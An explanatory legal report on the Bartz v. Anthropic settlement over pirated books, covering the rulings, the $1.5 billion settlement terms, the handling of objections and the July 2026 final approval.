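# Objections and open issues before final approval of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors

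## The lawsuit, the settlement and the legal test for approval

In the US copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors and publishers claimed that the artificial intelligence company Anthropic had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The parties settled for $1.5 billion. The case is a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group and the result binds everyone in the group who does not opt out. A judge must approve the settlement because most of the people giving up claims did not negotiate it. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, heard the request for final approval on 14 May 2026 but asked for further papers before deciding. She granted approval on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) overruled every objection but cut the fee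 of the authors' lawyers and the extra payments to the lead plaintiffs.

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, filed the suit on 19 August 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had by then collected books in two ways. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from three pirate collections: 196,640 from Books3, at least five million from Library Genesis (LibGen) and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). From 2024 it bought millions of printed books, had the bindings cut off and the pages scanned, and threw the paper away. The downloads and scans went into a central library that the company meant to keep permanently. Its engineers chose sets of books from that library to train language models.

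### Judge Alsup's rulings of 2025

Judge William Alsup, who had the case first, began with fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He assessed each use of the books separately in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), dated 23 June. He ruled that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". Nobody alleged that Claude had given users infringing copies of the plaintiffs' books. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, on the narrower ground that each digital file replaced one paper copy and stayed inside the company.

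Alsup did not extend fair use to the pirated copies. Anthropic argued that fair use should protect the downloads because they were a step towards training. Alsup treated the library as a separate use because the company had kept the files even after deciding not to train on them. He also found that the pirated copies replaced books that Anthropic could have bought and later did buy. He doubted that anyone could ever justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it was on sale, but he did not base his decision on that.

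The ruling did not find Anthropic liable. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on facts not in real dispute, so Alsup had to read the evidence about the pirated copies in the authors' favour. He refused to excuse those copies and ordered a trial on them and on damages. He also noted that authors could bring a different case if Claude's outputs ever infringed their books, and the settlement later left that possibility open.

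On 17 July Alsup decided who could take part in the trial. The plaintiffs had proposed classes for pirated books and for scanned books. The *Order on Class Certification* (2025) certified only one class, the owners of books that Anthropic took from LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic had objected that nobody could reliably identify the books and their owners. Alsup pointed out that the company had downloaded catalogues along with the files, and that the book numbers in those catalogues could be used to find copyright registrations.

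### A trial with large risks on both sides

Class certification expanded the dispute from a handful of titles to hundreds of thousands. US copyright law lets owners recover statutory damages, a sum for each infringed work, without proving actual loss. These damages could range from $200 a work, if Anthropic showed it had reasonably believed its copying was lawful, to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For the 482,460 works the parties eventually listed, the total would be between about $96 million and about $72 billion.

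Anthropic itself gave a higher figure in a brief to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, saying the class threatened "hundreds of billions of dollars in statutory damages", as Law360 reported. There was no final list of works yet, and Anthropic had been estimating damages on five million distinct titles. It also complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025).

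Without a settlement, the authors could have received nothing. Anthropic would have put its fair-use defence to the jury, and it was already seeking early appeals against both of Alsup's rulings. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) had set the trial for 1 December 2025, and on 11 August Alsup refused to pause the case while Anthropic pursued those appeals. MLex's *Anthropic bid to stay book authors' copyright class action denied* (2025) quotes him as saying that the jury might vindicate the company "completely", but that if Anthropic lost big, it would be "because what it did wrong was also big".

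Alsup thought some of these risks were greater than others. He later called the authors' case on the downloading strong and saw "almost no risk" that the main issues would break up the class, though disputes over who owned which book might. But the authors had no guarantee of a finding of wilfulness, or of an award that would survive years of appeals.

A first mediation failed in late spring. A second, under the former federal judge Layn Phillips, produced a binding term sheet on 25 August 2025, fourteen weeks before the trial date.

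### What Anthropic agreed to do

The parties signed the full *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) on 5 September. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion plus interest into a fund. After deductions for lawyers, administration and the lead plaintiffs, the fund pays an equal amount for every work with a valid claim. Before deductions, $1.5 billion is about $3,109 for each work on the list of covered works. Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each work on the list beyond 500,000, but the list never reached that number.

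None of the money can go back to Anthropic unless the settlement collapses, so the company gains nothing if authors fail to file claims. Unclaimed money is redistributed to those who did file, and only a remainder too small to distribute would go to an outside recipient that the court approves.

Anthropic pays the settlement in four instalments. It owed $300 million within five business days of preliminary approval, the court's first review, and owes another $300 million within five business days of final approval. The other two payments, of $450 million each, are due no later than twelve and twenty-four months after preliminary approval. Each of these two is due sooner if Anthropic raises at least $5 billion from investors, is sold, or completes a large stock-market flotation. They also earn interest at the three-month US Treasury bill rate. An appeal against final approval does not suspend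 any of the four payments.

The court appointed only two firms, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, to represent the class, and the court papers call them Class Counsel. In their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), they reported that by March 2026 Anthropic had paid the first instalment and confirmed a fundraising round large enough to bring forward the third. They said final approval would soon add another $750 million to the fund.

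Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and every copy derived from them, within thirty days of final judgment, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them as evidence. It keeps its scans of purchased books, and the agreement does not require it to delete or retrain any model. Anthropic stated that no part of either pirate collection was in the training data of any "commercially released" model. That statement does not cover its other models, and Alsup had written in the fair-use order that Anthropic trained models on portions of both collections.

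In return, class members release Anthropic from claims over its past torrenting (the file-sharing method it used to obtain the LibGen and PiLiMi copies), scanning, retention and use of the listed works, including use for training. The release covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025. It excludes all claims about the output of AI models and gives Anthropic no licence for future use.

Class Counsel's motion describes the surrendered claims as those arising from "alleged past torrenting", which is only the first item on the list. Alsup had ruled for Anthropic on training and scanning before he certified any class, and the authors could still have appealed. Under the full list, members who stay in the class give up the chance that a higher court would disagree with him about their listed books.

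### Who belongs to the class

A book brings its owners into the class only if it meets each part of the definition.

- **Source.** The book was in the versions of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded. A copy in Books3 alone does not count.
- **Identifier.** It has an ISBN, the standard number for published books, or an ASIN, the number that Amazon gives to items it sells, including self-published books.
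- **Registration.** The owner registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication. The registration must also predate Anthropic's download, which the agreement fixes at 10 August 2022, or fall within three months of publication.
- **Listing.** The book appears on the Works List, the parties' list of 482,460 works.

The registration rule follows from the remedy of statutory damages, which an owner who registers too late generally cannot recover. A certificate obtained within five years of publication also counts in court as presumptive proof of the facts stated in it. The rule let one trial deal with every book on common evidence, but it excluded authors who had never registered in the United States, even if Anthropic had plainly copied their books.

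A class member must be the legal or beneficial owner of the exclusive right to reproduce the book. A publisher that has taken over that right is the legal owner. An author who gave it up in exchange for royalties remains a beneficial owner, so a single book often has two or more class members. The class excludes Anthropic's directors, officers and employees, as well as staff of federal agencies and of the district court.

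The listing requirement removes doubt about which books are covered. In the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), Alsup explained that without it, a book could meet the class definition but be missing from the list, leaving a later court unsure whether its owner had released any claims. Under the wording he approved, a book missing from the list is outside the class and its owner keeps the right to sue, a result that several objectors disputed. The parties agreed that listed books met every condition concerning the work, so claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights.

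### Claiming, objecting and opting out

Class members had three courses open to them, besides doing nothing.

| Choice | Deadline | Payment | Right to sue over the released claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a claim | 30 March 2026 | Yes | Lost |
| Object | 9 February 2026 | Yes, with a claim | Lost if the judge approves |
| Opt out | 9 February 2026 | None | Kept |
| Do nothing | None | Only if a co-owner claims for the same work | Lost |

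Class members who object ask the judge to reject or change the settlement, but they remain bound by it. Objectors had to name the work, describe their interest in it and sign the objection personally, and they could also file a claim. Members who missed the deadline lost the right to object and to appeal.

Opting out meant leaving the class for a particular work, with no payment and no standing to object. Each person had to send an individually signed request, because the agreement barred mass opt-outs. Anyone who opted out had thirty days after the deadline to ask to rejoin. Anthropic could cancel the settlement if opt-outs passed a threshold, which is blank in the public copy of the agreement.

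An author who thought $3,000 was far too little could stay in the settlement and object, but would be left with the $3,000 if the objection failed. The alternative was to opt out and sue Anthropic separately.

### What the judge had to find

Rule 23(e)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge approve a class settlement only after a hearing and a finding that it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge considers whether the lead plaintiffs and their lawyers represented the class adequately, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate and whether the deal treats class members equitably relative to each other. In assessing the relief, the judge takes into account the cost, risk and delay of trial and appeal, the method of distributing the money, the terms of the lawyers' fee, and any side agreements.

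The Ninth Circuit adds eight factors from *Churchill Village v. General Electric* (2004), most of which overlap with the rule. A judge weighs the strength of the plaintiffs' case; the risk, expense and likely length of further litigation; the risk of losing class status; and the amount offered. The judge also considers how far discovery had gone, the views of experienced counsel, whether a government participant is involved, and the reaction of class members. The court also looks for signs of collusion, such as a promise by the defendant not to contest the lawyers' fee, but Anthropic kept the right to contest it.

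Solid evidence supported some of these factors. The two sides had conducted 20 depositions in total, and the authors' lawyers had received more than two million pages from Anthropic, so they knew what their clients were giving up by settling. The lawyers' praise for the deal is weaker support, since they stood to be paid from it.

The reaction of the class is harder to interpret. The settlement administrator counted 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, while claims had been filed for 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent of those listed, by mid-April 2026. But on 19 March, more than a month after the opt-out deadline, only about 55 percent of listed works had a claim. Much of the final total therefore came from people who could no longer opt out and could only choose whether to claim payment.

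The test for approval does not require the best possible deal. The Ninth Circuit held in *Hanlon v. Chrysler Corp.* (1998), following *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1982), that courts must approve or reject a class settlement as a whole and may not delete or replace its provisions. Under the *Bartz* agreement, either side could withdraw if the judge refused final judgment in any material respect.

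The parties left some questions to Martínez-Olguín. She could narrow or broaden the release without giving anyone the right to withdraw from the settlement. She also set the lawyers' fee and the lead plaintiffs' awards, and any amount she cut from them would stay in the fund. She could not order Anthropic to pay more for each book.

The power to refuse approval still gives a judge leverage, and Alsup had used it. For preliminary approval, he only had to find that the settlement would likely pass the final test, but at a hearing on 8 September 2025 he postponed his decision and put 34 questions to the parties. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September, after they had produced a plan for dividing the money. The approval was conditional on further changes to the notice for class members. He issued his written opinion on 17 October.

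Alsup then retired, and the court reassigned the case to Martínez-Olguín, whose name is on the March 2026 motion for final approval. She had not supervised the discovery or heard the arguments on fair use. Her final order relies largely on quotations from Alsup's opinion when it addresses the strength of the authors' case, the extent of discovery and the absence of collusion. Alsup wrote that opinion before most of the objections reached the court.

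## How objections reached the judge and what she ordered at the May hearing

Many of the objections came as letters from authors who had no lawyer. The class notice required them to write directly to the court. *Learn About Your Four Options and Due Dates*, a page on the Bartz v. Anthropic settlement website, at first gave the deadline as 29 January 2026, which the judge later extended to 9 February. Court staff then entered each letter on the docket, the numbered record of everything filed in a case. They sealed most of the letters from public view and took until April to enter some of the others.

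### Letters under seal

Lea Bishop, a professor of copyright law, mailed her objection on the last day. She believed that Anthropic had downloaded four books she had written or edited and that the parties had wrongly left them off the Works List. Bishop (2026) complained in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* that the clerk had sealed her letter, although she had not asked for secrecy and no judge had ordered it. Class Counsel acknowledged that the same thing had happened to many other letters in their *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), a draft of the ruling they hoped to obtain.

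The sealing made it hard to tell how much opposition there was. On 4 February, a blogger following the case wrote in *Mis-Anthropic (6)* (Scrivener's Error, 2026) that no further objections had come in, "unless there's a full seal on one". Nineteen of the entries the judge later unsealed have lower docket numbers than her 26 January order, so sealed letters were already on the docket by that date.

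Class members therefore had not seen most of what other members had written when they chose whether to object, opt out or claim. The February deadline and the 30 March deadline for claims had passed before the court opened the letters. In January, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had complained of "an epidemic of oversealing" in its *Order on Sealing Motions* (2026), but that order concerned documents the two sides wanted to keep secret.

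On 2 April Bishop asked the judge to unseal her objection and everyone else's. She pointed out that Class Counsel wanted the court to overrule letters that the public could not read. Class Counsel did not oppose her request.

### The order of 8 April

Martínez-Olguín granted the request six days later. In a two-page order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) listed 43 docket entries for the clerk to unseal, a few of them duplicates. The judge also disclosed that the court had found more objections, received earlier in the year, that staff had still not entered. To give staff time to enter them, she moved the hearing on final approval and fees from 23 April to 14 May. The new date also resolved a request for postponement that Stacy Werner, an objector, had made on 12 March.

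The judge then ordered Class Counsel to file any objections they had received that were missing from the docket by 10 April. They also had to file a revised proposed order addressing all the additional objections by 30 April. She asked for an editable Word version of the revised order and a copy marking every change from the earlier draft.

A proposed order is a ruling that one side drafts for the judge, who can sign it, change it or disregard it. Class Counsel had supplied a first version in March, before the missing letters came to light. The judge did not explain why she wanted the changes marked, but a marked copy, or redline, would show her and the objectors which objections had received a new answer and which old answers Class Counsel had rewritten.

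In the 22-page redline of 30 April, Class Counsel raised their count of objections and comments from 41 to 52. In March they had proposed only overruling requests from people outside the class to add books, but now they also proposed striking them "in many cases". Authors Alliance, a US nonprofit for authors, summarised the draft on the day of the hearing in *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026), calling it a "category-by-category roadmap" for disposing of the objections and cautioning that the judge might not follow it.

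Despite the April order, at least six of the letters on the judge's list, including Bishop's, were still sealed on 20 April, according to a correction in Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The organisation could find no reason for this. It was quoting from Bishop's letter by the day of the hearing, so the clerk had presumably unsealed it by then.

Class Counsel had themselves been holding at least one objection to the settlement, a letter from Robert Jacobson. They had mentioned the letter without filing it, and their draft ruling called his objection invalid because it was not on the docket. They attached the letter to their papers of 30 April, although the judge had set 10 April as the date for filing such letters.

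### Why people outside the class could not object

In the order that opened Bishop's letter, Martínez-Olguín also denied her request to speak at the hearing for fifteen minutes and use visual aids, because Bishop was not a member of the class and so lacked standing.

Standing, the right to bring a complaint before a court, depends on having something at stake. The judge relied on *In re Cathode Ray Tube Antitrust Litigation* (2020), in which another judge of the same district struck objections from people outside a class. Class Counsel also cited *In re Hydroxycut* (2013), where the court struck an objection because the objector had not proved that he belonged to the class. They argued that in *Bartz* nobody had standing to complain about an unlisted book, because the settlement did not affect it.

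Bishop called this reasoning circular because the parties had defined the class and were now using that definition to silence people who said it was wrong. She compared it to a settlement that paid Honduran workers and left out their Nicaraguan colleagues. No court, she wrote, would refuse to hear the Nicaraguans because only Hondurans were members. She argued that Rule 23 requires judges to hear class members but doesn't bar them from hearing others. Her filing cited no decision that had allowed excluded people to object.

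In her ruling of 20 July, Judge Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that claims over books missing from the Works List are "preserved and unaffected by the Settlement", even if those books appear to meet every other condition for class membership. Their owners can still sue Anthropic.

That breaks the circle as a matter of law. In Bishop's example, the Nicaraguan workers would also keep their claims and could pursue them without overturning the Hondurans' settlement. But keeping a claim is a less satisfactory answer to the excluded owners' grievance. For owners who registered too late for statutory damages, or never registered, the surviving claim may be worth too little to pay for a lawsuit. Excluded owners wanted a share of this fund, which the judge could not write into the agreement.

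Under the rule, Bishop also could not press complaints unrelated to excluded books. Much of her filing concerned how authors and publishers would divide the money, an issue on which she had no standing. Her motion to unseal had more effect than her objection because it made public the letters of people who did have standing.

In the final order, the judge struck every objection from a non-member but also overruled those objections on their merits. She did not identify which objectors were non-members. Someone who complained about an unlisted book can therefore find an answer in the order but can't tell whether the court accepted their letter as an objection.

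### Late and misdirected letters

Class Counsel asked the judge to overrule another group of objections for procedural defects, whatever their merits, and to treat each defect as an "independent ground" for doing so. Two objectors, Johnson (not the lead plaintiff Kirk Wallace Johnson) and Ifeld, had emailed the settlement administrator instead of writing to the court. Michelle Willingham Leonard had submitted her objection on 1 April, seven weeks late. The novelist Victoria Pinder had also missed the deadline, submitting hers on 9 April, and had not sent it to the court.

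Martínez-Olguín refused to overrule any objection docketed by 14 May for the procedural faults Class Counsel had listed. In a footnote to the final order, she cited delays in docketing some objections and said Class Counsel had known of others but "elected not to file them on the record".

The judge's reasons fit some of these letters better than others. Jacobson could fairly say that Class Counsel had his objection and left it off the record. Leonard and Pinder wrote after the deadline, and not because of any delay in the clerk's office. But a single cut-off date meant the judge did not have to investigate what had happened to each letter and who was to blame. Members who missed the deadline stood to lose the right to appeal as well as the right to object.

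The judge was stricter after 14 May. On 30 June, the entertainment lawyer Donald Passman asked to leave the class and filed an objection in case she refused. She overruled the objection because it was late. The footnote did not help Bishop either, because Bishop's exclusion from the class was a question of standing, which an earlier postmark could not fix.

### The hearing of 14 May

Timely objectors could address the judge by video link, and the court streamed the proceedings. Seven objectors spoke for two minutes each, and a lawyer representing several others had five minutes, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Final Approval of Class Settlement Hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026). That gave objectors nineteen minutes in total. When the new date was announced, the same blog, which covers AI copyright cases, had warned in *Judge Martinez-Olguin pushes back Final Approval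 of Settlement Hearing* (2026) that "this could be a long hearing".

A second Authors Alliance post, also titled *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026), has the fullest account of what they said.

| Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|
| Stacy Werner, lawyer and author of seven books | Independent authors, and publishers who failed to register books |
| Victoria Pinder | One payment for several books registered as a group |
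| Matthew Chase | Books published under pseudonyms |
| Natasha Grace | Group registration, and a way to submit titles for inclusion |
| George Tombs | Continuing use of books, including unregistered ones |
| Robert Jacobson | The size of the payment |
| Ramsey Hootman | A single payment for continuing profits |
| James Bartolomei, lawyer for several objectors | Court papers missing from the settlement website |

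Pinder and Jacobson each got two minutes to speak, even though Class Counsel had called their objections invalid. Bartolomei asked for class members to have 35 more days to decide whether to opt out. He said nothing he wanted would take "a dollar away" from anyone who had filed a claim, according to Courthouse News' *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement*.

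Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey, speaking for the class, told the judge that the reasons to approve the deal had "only gotten stronger". Claims now covered 92.77 percent of the listed works, or about 448,000 books. Some reports described this share of books as a share of people. Courthouse News wrote that nearly 93 percent of the class had claimed, and Miller (2026), reporting for MLex, wrote that the lawyers had cited "more than 90 percent of class members". Authors Alliance had pointed out before the hearing that some large publishers hold rights in tens of thousands of works, so the share of eligible people who had claimed was probably lower.

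Class Counsel also argued that the objections reflected well on the settlement, because so many came from authors and publishers who wanted to be in it. The argument has some merit, since an author who asks to be included does think that $3,000 is better than nothing. But Class Counsel were also asking the judge to strike these same letters for lack of standing. Their April draft had used the argument to defend the lawyers' fee, and Martínez-Olguín left it out of the corresponding part of her ruling.

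Most of the judge's own questions were about money for people other than ordinary class members. She pressed Class Counsel on their fee, the reserve for future costs and the proposed $50,000 for each lead plaintiff. She also asked about class members who had tried to opt out after the deadline.

The judge spent less time on the objections. Several objectors had complained in writing that the April draft did not answer their points. Pinder, for instance, had asked why books registered as a group should count as one. Class Counsel had replied that any author can register a book individually, which does not help an author who has already registered books together. The judge told Class Counsel to address such points directly, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

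### One more week for papers

Martínez-Olguín did not rule from the bench. She issued a short written order the same day that set a 21 May deadline for everything she requested.

Anthropic could file up to two pages on why the court should not honour late opt-outs. Authors Guild's *Court Holds Hearing on Approval of Anthropic Settlement* describes the disagreement at the hearing that led to this request. Class Counsel had already agreed to let members leave the class if they had a good excuse for missing the deadline. When the judge questioned them, they agreed to also release the handful who had offered no excuse. Anthropic's lawyers objected because anyone who left the class could sue the company.

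The judge ordered the plaintiffs to file another revised proposed order, with a redline against the draft of 30 April. In April she had asked for a draft that addressed the additional objections. This time she asked for one "substantively addressing objections", which meant giving reasons.

The judge wrote in her order that the court did not need further papers from objectors and would not consider any. They had already written to the court, several had filed replies, and some had just spoken, so another round would have given them a third or fourth chance. But the order also prevented them from responding to whatever Class Counsel wrote next about their objections.

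Press reports gave a different impression of what the judge was waiting for. Brittain (2026), in *US judge considers Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of authors' lawsuit*, reported for Reuters that the judge had not granted approval and had instead asked for more detail on issues including lawyers' fees and the lead plaintiffs' payments. The Next Web's *Federal judge holds back on Anthropic's $1.5bn author settlement* (2026) reported that she declined to sign off until she received that detail. Miller also reported that she would need more information about fees and costs before approving the settlement.

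These reports reflect the judge's questions in court fairly well, but her written order did not ask for any papers on fees, costs or lead plaintiffs. It also did not delay the case for long. She wanted brief papers to "help keep this moving", Courthouse News quoted her as saying, and gave the lawyers seven days to file them. When she cut the fee in July, she cited papers filed before the hearing and statements Class Counsel had made at it.

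The judge's April order had postponed the hearing by three weeks so that staff could process the objections, and her May order added one week for papers. She set no date for her decision, as The Next Web reported. The Authors Guild, a professional body for US writers, expected a decision shortly after the papers came in, but she took another sixty days.

### From the drafts to the ruling

In her ruling of 20 July, Martínez-Olguín counted 54 objections or comments, two more than Class Counsel had listed in April and one more than Courthouse News had reported from the hearing.

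The number is a poor measure of how many class members opposed the deal. Some of the 54 writers were not in the class, and the judge named Bond, Miles and Mahmud as members who had written in support. She also listed Bond and Miles as objecting to the lawyers' fee, and Miles had told the court to approve the settlement if it held the fee to 15 percent. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, labelled their two filings "objections" but were asking to leave the class late. The low count was also weak evidence that members were satisfied, because the court had hidden most of the letters until the deadline had passed.

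Class Counsel responded to the May order with Dkt. 672, which the judge called a "second supplemental proposed order". She cited it only once, for an updated count of late opt-out requests, which had risen by four since 19 March to nine. She allowed only the requests from Esquivel and Castells, which the April draft would have denied for the time being. She did not cite a brief from Anthropic responding to her invitation.

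The final order keeps the April draft's headings and much of its wording. Several of the new passages answer objections more fully. Some of the new material may come from Class Counsel's second draft and some from the judge.

One objector, Chinonto Chakanga, complained that important court papers stayed sealed until shortly before the opt-out deadline. In April, Class Counsel responded only by comparing the length of the notice period with the district's 35-day guideline. In the July ruling, Martínez-Olguín added that the court's main decisions, including the one on fair use, were available on its website and gave class members enough information to decide. Objectors also questioned the neutrality of Theodore Cheng, the Special Master who decides disputes over how the payment for a work is shared. The April draft dismissed this concern, "finding no basis" for it. Martínez-Olguín explained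 that before appointing Cheng, the court had reviewed his credentials and his certification that he had no conflicts.

She dropped the assurance that anyone can register a work individually and relied on the fact that owners of excluded books keep their claims.

The judge gave other objectors much less attention. Pinder had written to the court several times about group registrations and had raised them again at the hearing. The judge mentioned them once in her ruling, in a sentence that also rejected complaints from federal employees and from owners who never registered, on the ground that only listed works are in the class. That does not explain why a listed group of books should earn one payment. The ruling does not specifically mention Chase's complaint about pseudonyms. The judge listed his filings among the requests to expand the Works List and overruled them with the rest.

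In their March motion, Class Counsel described two objections, Bishop's and one from a class member named Ruden, as complaints that the dispute process left out authors' agents and that Cheng would favour publishers. Bishop told the court in April that this misrepresented her objection, which was that the plan presumed publishers were entitled to any of the authors' money. Class Counsel kept their description in the April draft, where they asked the judge to strike Bishop's objection because she was outside the class. In July, Martínez-Olguín described both letters in almost the same words as Class Counsel and overruled the objections by defending Cheng's appointment. She did not mention Bishop's argument about the publishers' share.

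## Whether the payment and other terms gave authors enough

In her final order, Judge Martínez-Olguín listed twenty objectors who thought the settlement paid too little. One of them, Robert Jacobson, told her at the May hearing that $3,000 was a small fraction of the $150,000 a jury could award for each work. He also complained that nobody could work out a fair payment for a particular book, because authors did not know how Anthropic had used each one in training. Authors Alliance reported that Ramsey Hootman asked why a single payment should end the matter if Anthropic kept profiting from the books.

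Others thought the settlement was too lenient on Anthropic. Johnson, an objector, wrote that the company was buying its way out of mass piracy at a "discounted" rate. Authors Alliance quoted the letter's warning that other firms would find it cheaper to steal books and settle later than to license them. Some objectors compared the total with Anthropic's gains or its valuation.

### The payment and the range of possible awards

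Whether $3,109 a work, before deductions, was too low depends on what a jury would have awarded and how likely the authors were to win.

| Award per work | When the law allows it | Total for all listed works | Chance of winning that would match the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum, if Anthropic proved it reasonably believed its copying was lawful | $96 million | None; the settlement pays more than a certain win |
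| $750 | Minimum for ordinary infringement | $362 million | None; the settlement pays more than a certain win |
| $30,000 | Maximum for ordinary infringement | $14.5 billion | About 10 percent |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion | About 2 percent |

The last column gives the chance of winning at which pursuing that award would be worth $3,109 on average, ignoring delay.

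An award of $750 a work would have given the authors less than a quarter of the settlement's $3,109, but an award far below the $150,000 maximum could still have beaten the settlement. If the authors had an even chance of winning and keeping the award, an average of about $6,200 a work would have been worth as much as the settlement. A jury could have awarded that without finding that Anthropic had infringed wilfully, so objectors who relied on the maximum could have argued that $3,109 was low without it.

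Judge Alsup preferred to compare the payment with smaller sums. In his October 2025 opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he noted that it was four times the $750 minimum. According to a study cited by Class Counsel, that minimum was also the most common award in copyright cases. The payment was also roughly ten times the most that the proposed Google Books settlement would have paid for a book. A New York judge rejected that settlement in 2011 because it would have released future claims.

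Both comparisons are weak evidence. The most common award can be far below the average, and the study was not limited to class actions, let alone to cases in which a company copied millions of books. The Google Books figure comes from a deal that no court approved.

Martínez-Olguín repeated the comparison with $750 but called it the minimum for wilful infringement. She then quoted Alsup's sentence calling it the minimum for "ordinary infringement". Class Counsel's *Proposed Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), filed in March, had used the word "willful". Alsup's description is correct, because a finding of wilfulness raises the maximum from $30,000 to $150,000 but leaves the minimum at $750. The error doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it may lead readers to think that authors received four times a special rate for deliberate infringement.

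At the preliminary approval hearing, Alsup suggested that damages might be much lower, at "$1 or $5 or $10", because he had ruled that Anthropic could buy a book for $1 at a library sale, scan it and use it. Class Counsel quoted this in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement*. Those figures cannot be statutory damages, which start at $200 and were available for every listed book. Still, jurors who heard how cheaply Anthropic could have bought the books might have awarded amounts near the bottom of the statutory range.

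The $1 book also bears on Johnson's complaint about deterrence. Under Alsup's rulings, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each listed book and trained on it lawfully, for far less than $3,109 each. Even spread over the seven million or more files that Anthropic took from LibGen and PiLiMi, the $1.5 billion comes to as much as $214 a file, more than most books cost. Piracy therefore cost Anthropic more than buying the books would have. If a higher court later required a licence for training, the price of that licence would be the better comparison, and Johnson might be right.

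Class Counsel acknowledged the deterrence objection in their motion but answered it with the same points about risk and award size that they used for every complaint about money. Martínez-Olguín did not discuss deterrence.

### What the authors risked by going to trial

The judge's main answer was that the objectors had not made "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a trial". She was quoting a 2021 decision approving a settlement over Facebook's use of facial recognition.

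The most obvious risk was losing to Anthropic's fair-use defence. Even if that defence failed, authors might have received only the $200 minimum per work, less than 7 percent of the settlement payment. Appeal judges would then have considered fair use without deferring to Alsup, in an area of law that was changing quickly.

These risks justify a considerable discount. Its size is harder to judge, because Alsup thought the authors had a strong case on the downloading. Neither Class Counsel in their motion nor Martínez-Olguín in her ruling estimated the chance of losing or the award a jury would probably have made.

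She also cited Anthropic's challenge to the class. On 31 July 2025 the company had asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal class certification, and it later asked for an emergency halt to the case. The authors' lawyers filed their opposition to the halt on 25 August, the day they signed the term sheet. Without the class, each owner would have had to sue separately, and few could have afforded to do that over one book.

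This was the weakest of Martínez-Olguín's reasons. The Ninth Circuit had not agreed to hear the appeal, and Class Counsel said they had been confident of defeating it. She also left out Alsup's view that the main issues were very unlikely to break up the class.

A court might also have reduced a very large award. Statutory damages that seem reasonable for one book can become grossly excessive when multiplied by hundreds of thousands, and the constitutional guarantee of due process may then require a reduction. The judge in the Facebook case had warned that a "multi-billion dollar verdict could create its own major risk for the class". Martínez-Olguín quoted the warning, as Class Counsel had in their March draft.

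That is a good reason not to value the case at $72.4 billion, but it does less to explain a settlement of $1.5 billion. If a court had cut the maximum award by 90%, the class would still have been left with $7.2 billion, almost five times the settlement. Anthropic might not have been able to pay that much, and the judge did mention that a defendant's finances might change during years of litigation.

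Delay also lowers the value of an award, but it accounts for little of the gap between $3,109 and a large award. At 5 percent interest, a four-year wait reduces an award's present value by less than a fifth. The settlement also involves a wait, since Anthropic's last instalment may not arrive until September 2027.

Given these risks, the authors could reasonably accept far less than $150,000 a work. The risks don't show that $3,109 was a better figure than $2,000 or $6,000, but the law did not require that. In *Officers for Justice*, the Ninth Circuit held that a settlement is not unfair merely because it pays a fraction of what the class might have won. Class Counsel also cited *Cottle v. Plaid* (2021), in which a judge accepted payments of $10 to $39 although the statute allowed $5,000 for each violation. That was less than 1 percent of the possible award, compared with about 2 percent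 in *Bartz*.

The better evidence for the figure itself is that two well-informed sides, both with a great deal to lose, negotiated it with the help of a former judge. Authors who remained unconvinced could opt out.

### One price for every book

Dale Carson proposed higher payments for books that served a "more important function" than fiction and humour, and for books that Anthropic's models often referred to. Class Counsel replied that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books without regard to their individual value. Alsup had approved equal payments for much the same reason, that the company "pirated works alike".

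This also answers part of Jacobson's complaint about missing information. Alsup had ruled that training was lawful, so the surviving claim concerned the downloading and didn't depend on whether, or how heavily, Anthropic later trained on a book. But a jury choosing a figure between $750 and $150,000 might well have wanted to know what the company did with its copies.

### Claims and opt-outs

Martínez-Olguín called the class's response "overwhelmingly favorable", relying mainly on the claims rate. As of 19 March, 99,450 claims covered 264,809 works, which Class Counsel put at 54 percent of the list. By mid-April, after the claims deadline, the rate had passed 91 percent, and it rose slightly before the hearing.

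Pierce Story's December objection that the claims rate did "not bode well for full participation" no longer holds, because the rate had more than tripled by March. The fund pays per work, so a count of works is the right measure of how widely the money will be distributed.

The claims rate is a poor measure of what authors thought of the deal, because a work counts as claimed once any of its owners files. If a publisher claims for 100 books by 100 different authors, the rate for those books is 100 percent even if none of the authors has responded. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that Bloomsbury announced 14,087 of its titles were on the settlement's list, which is nearly 3 percent of all listed works.

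Large publishers probably account for much of the late rise. Class Counsel told the judge in March that they still expected claims from "some of the largest class members", and over the next four weeks the total grew by 175,681 works.

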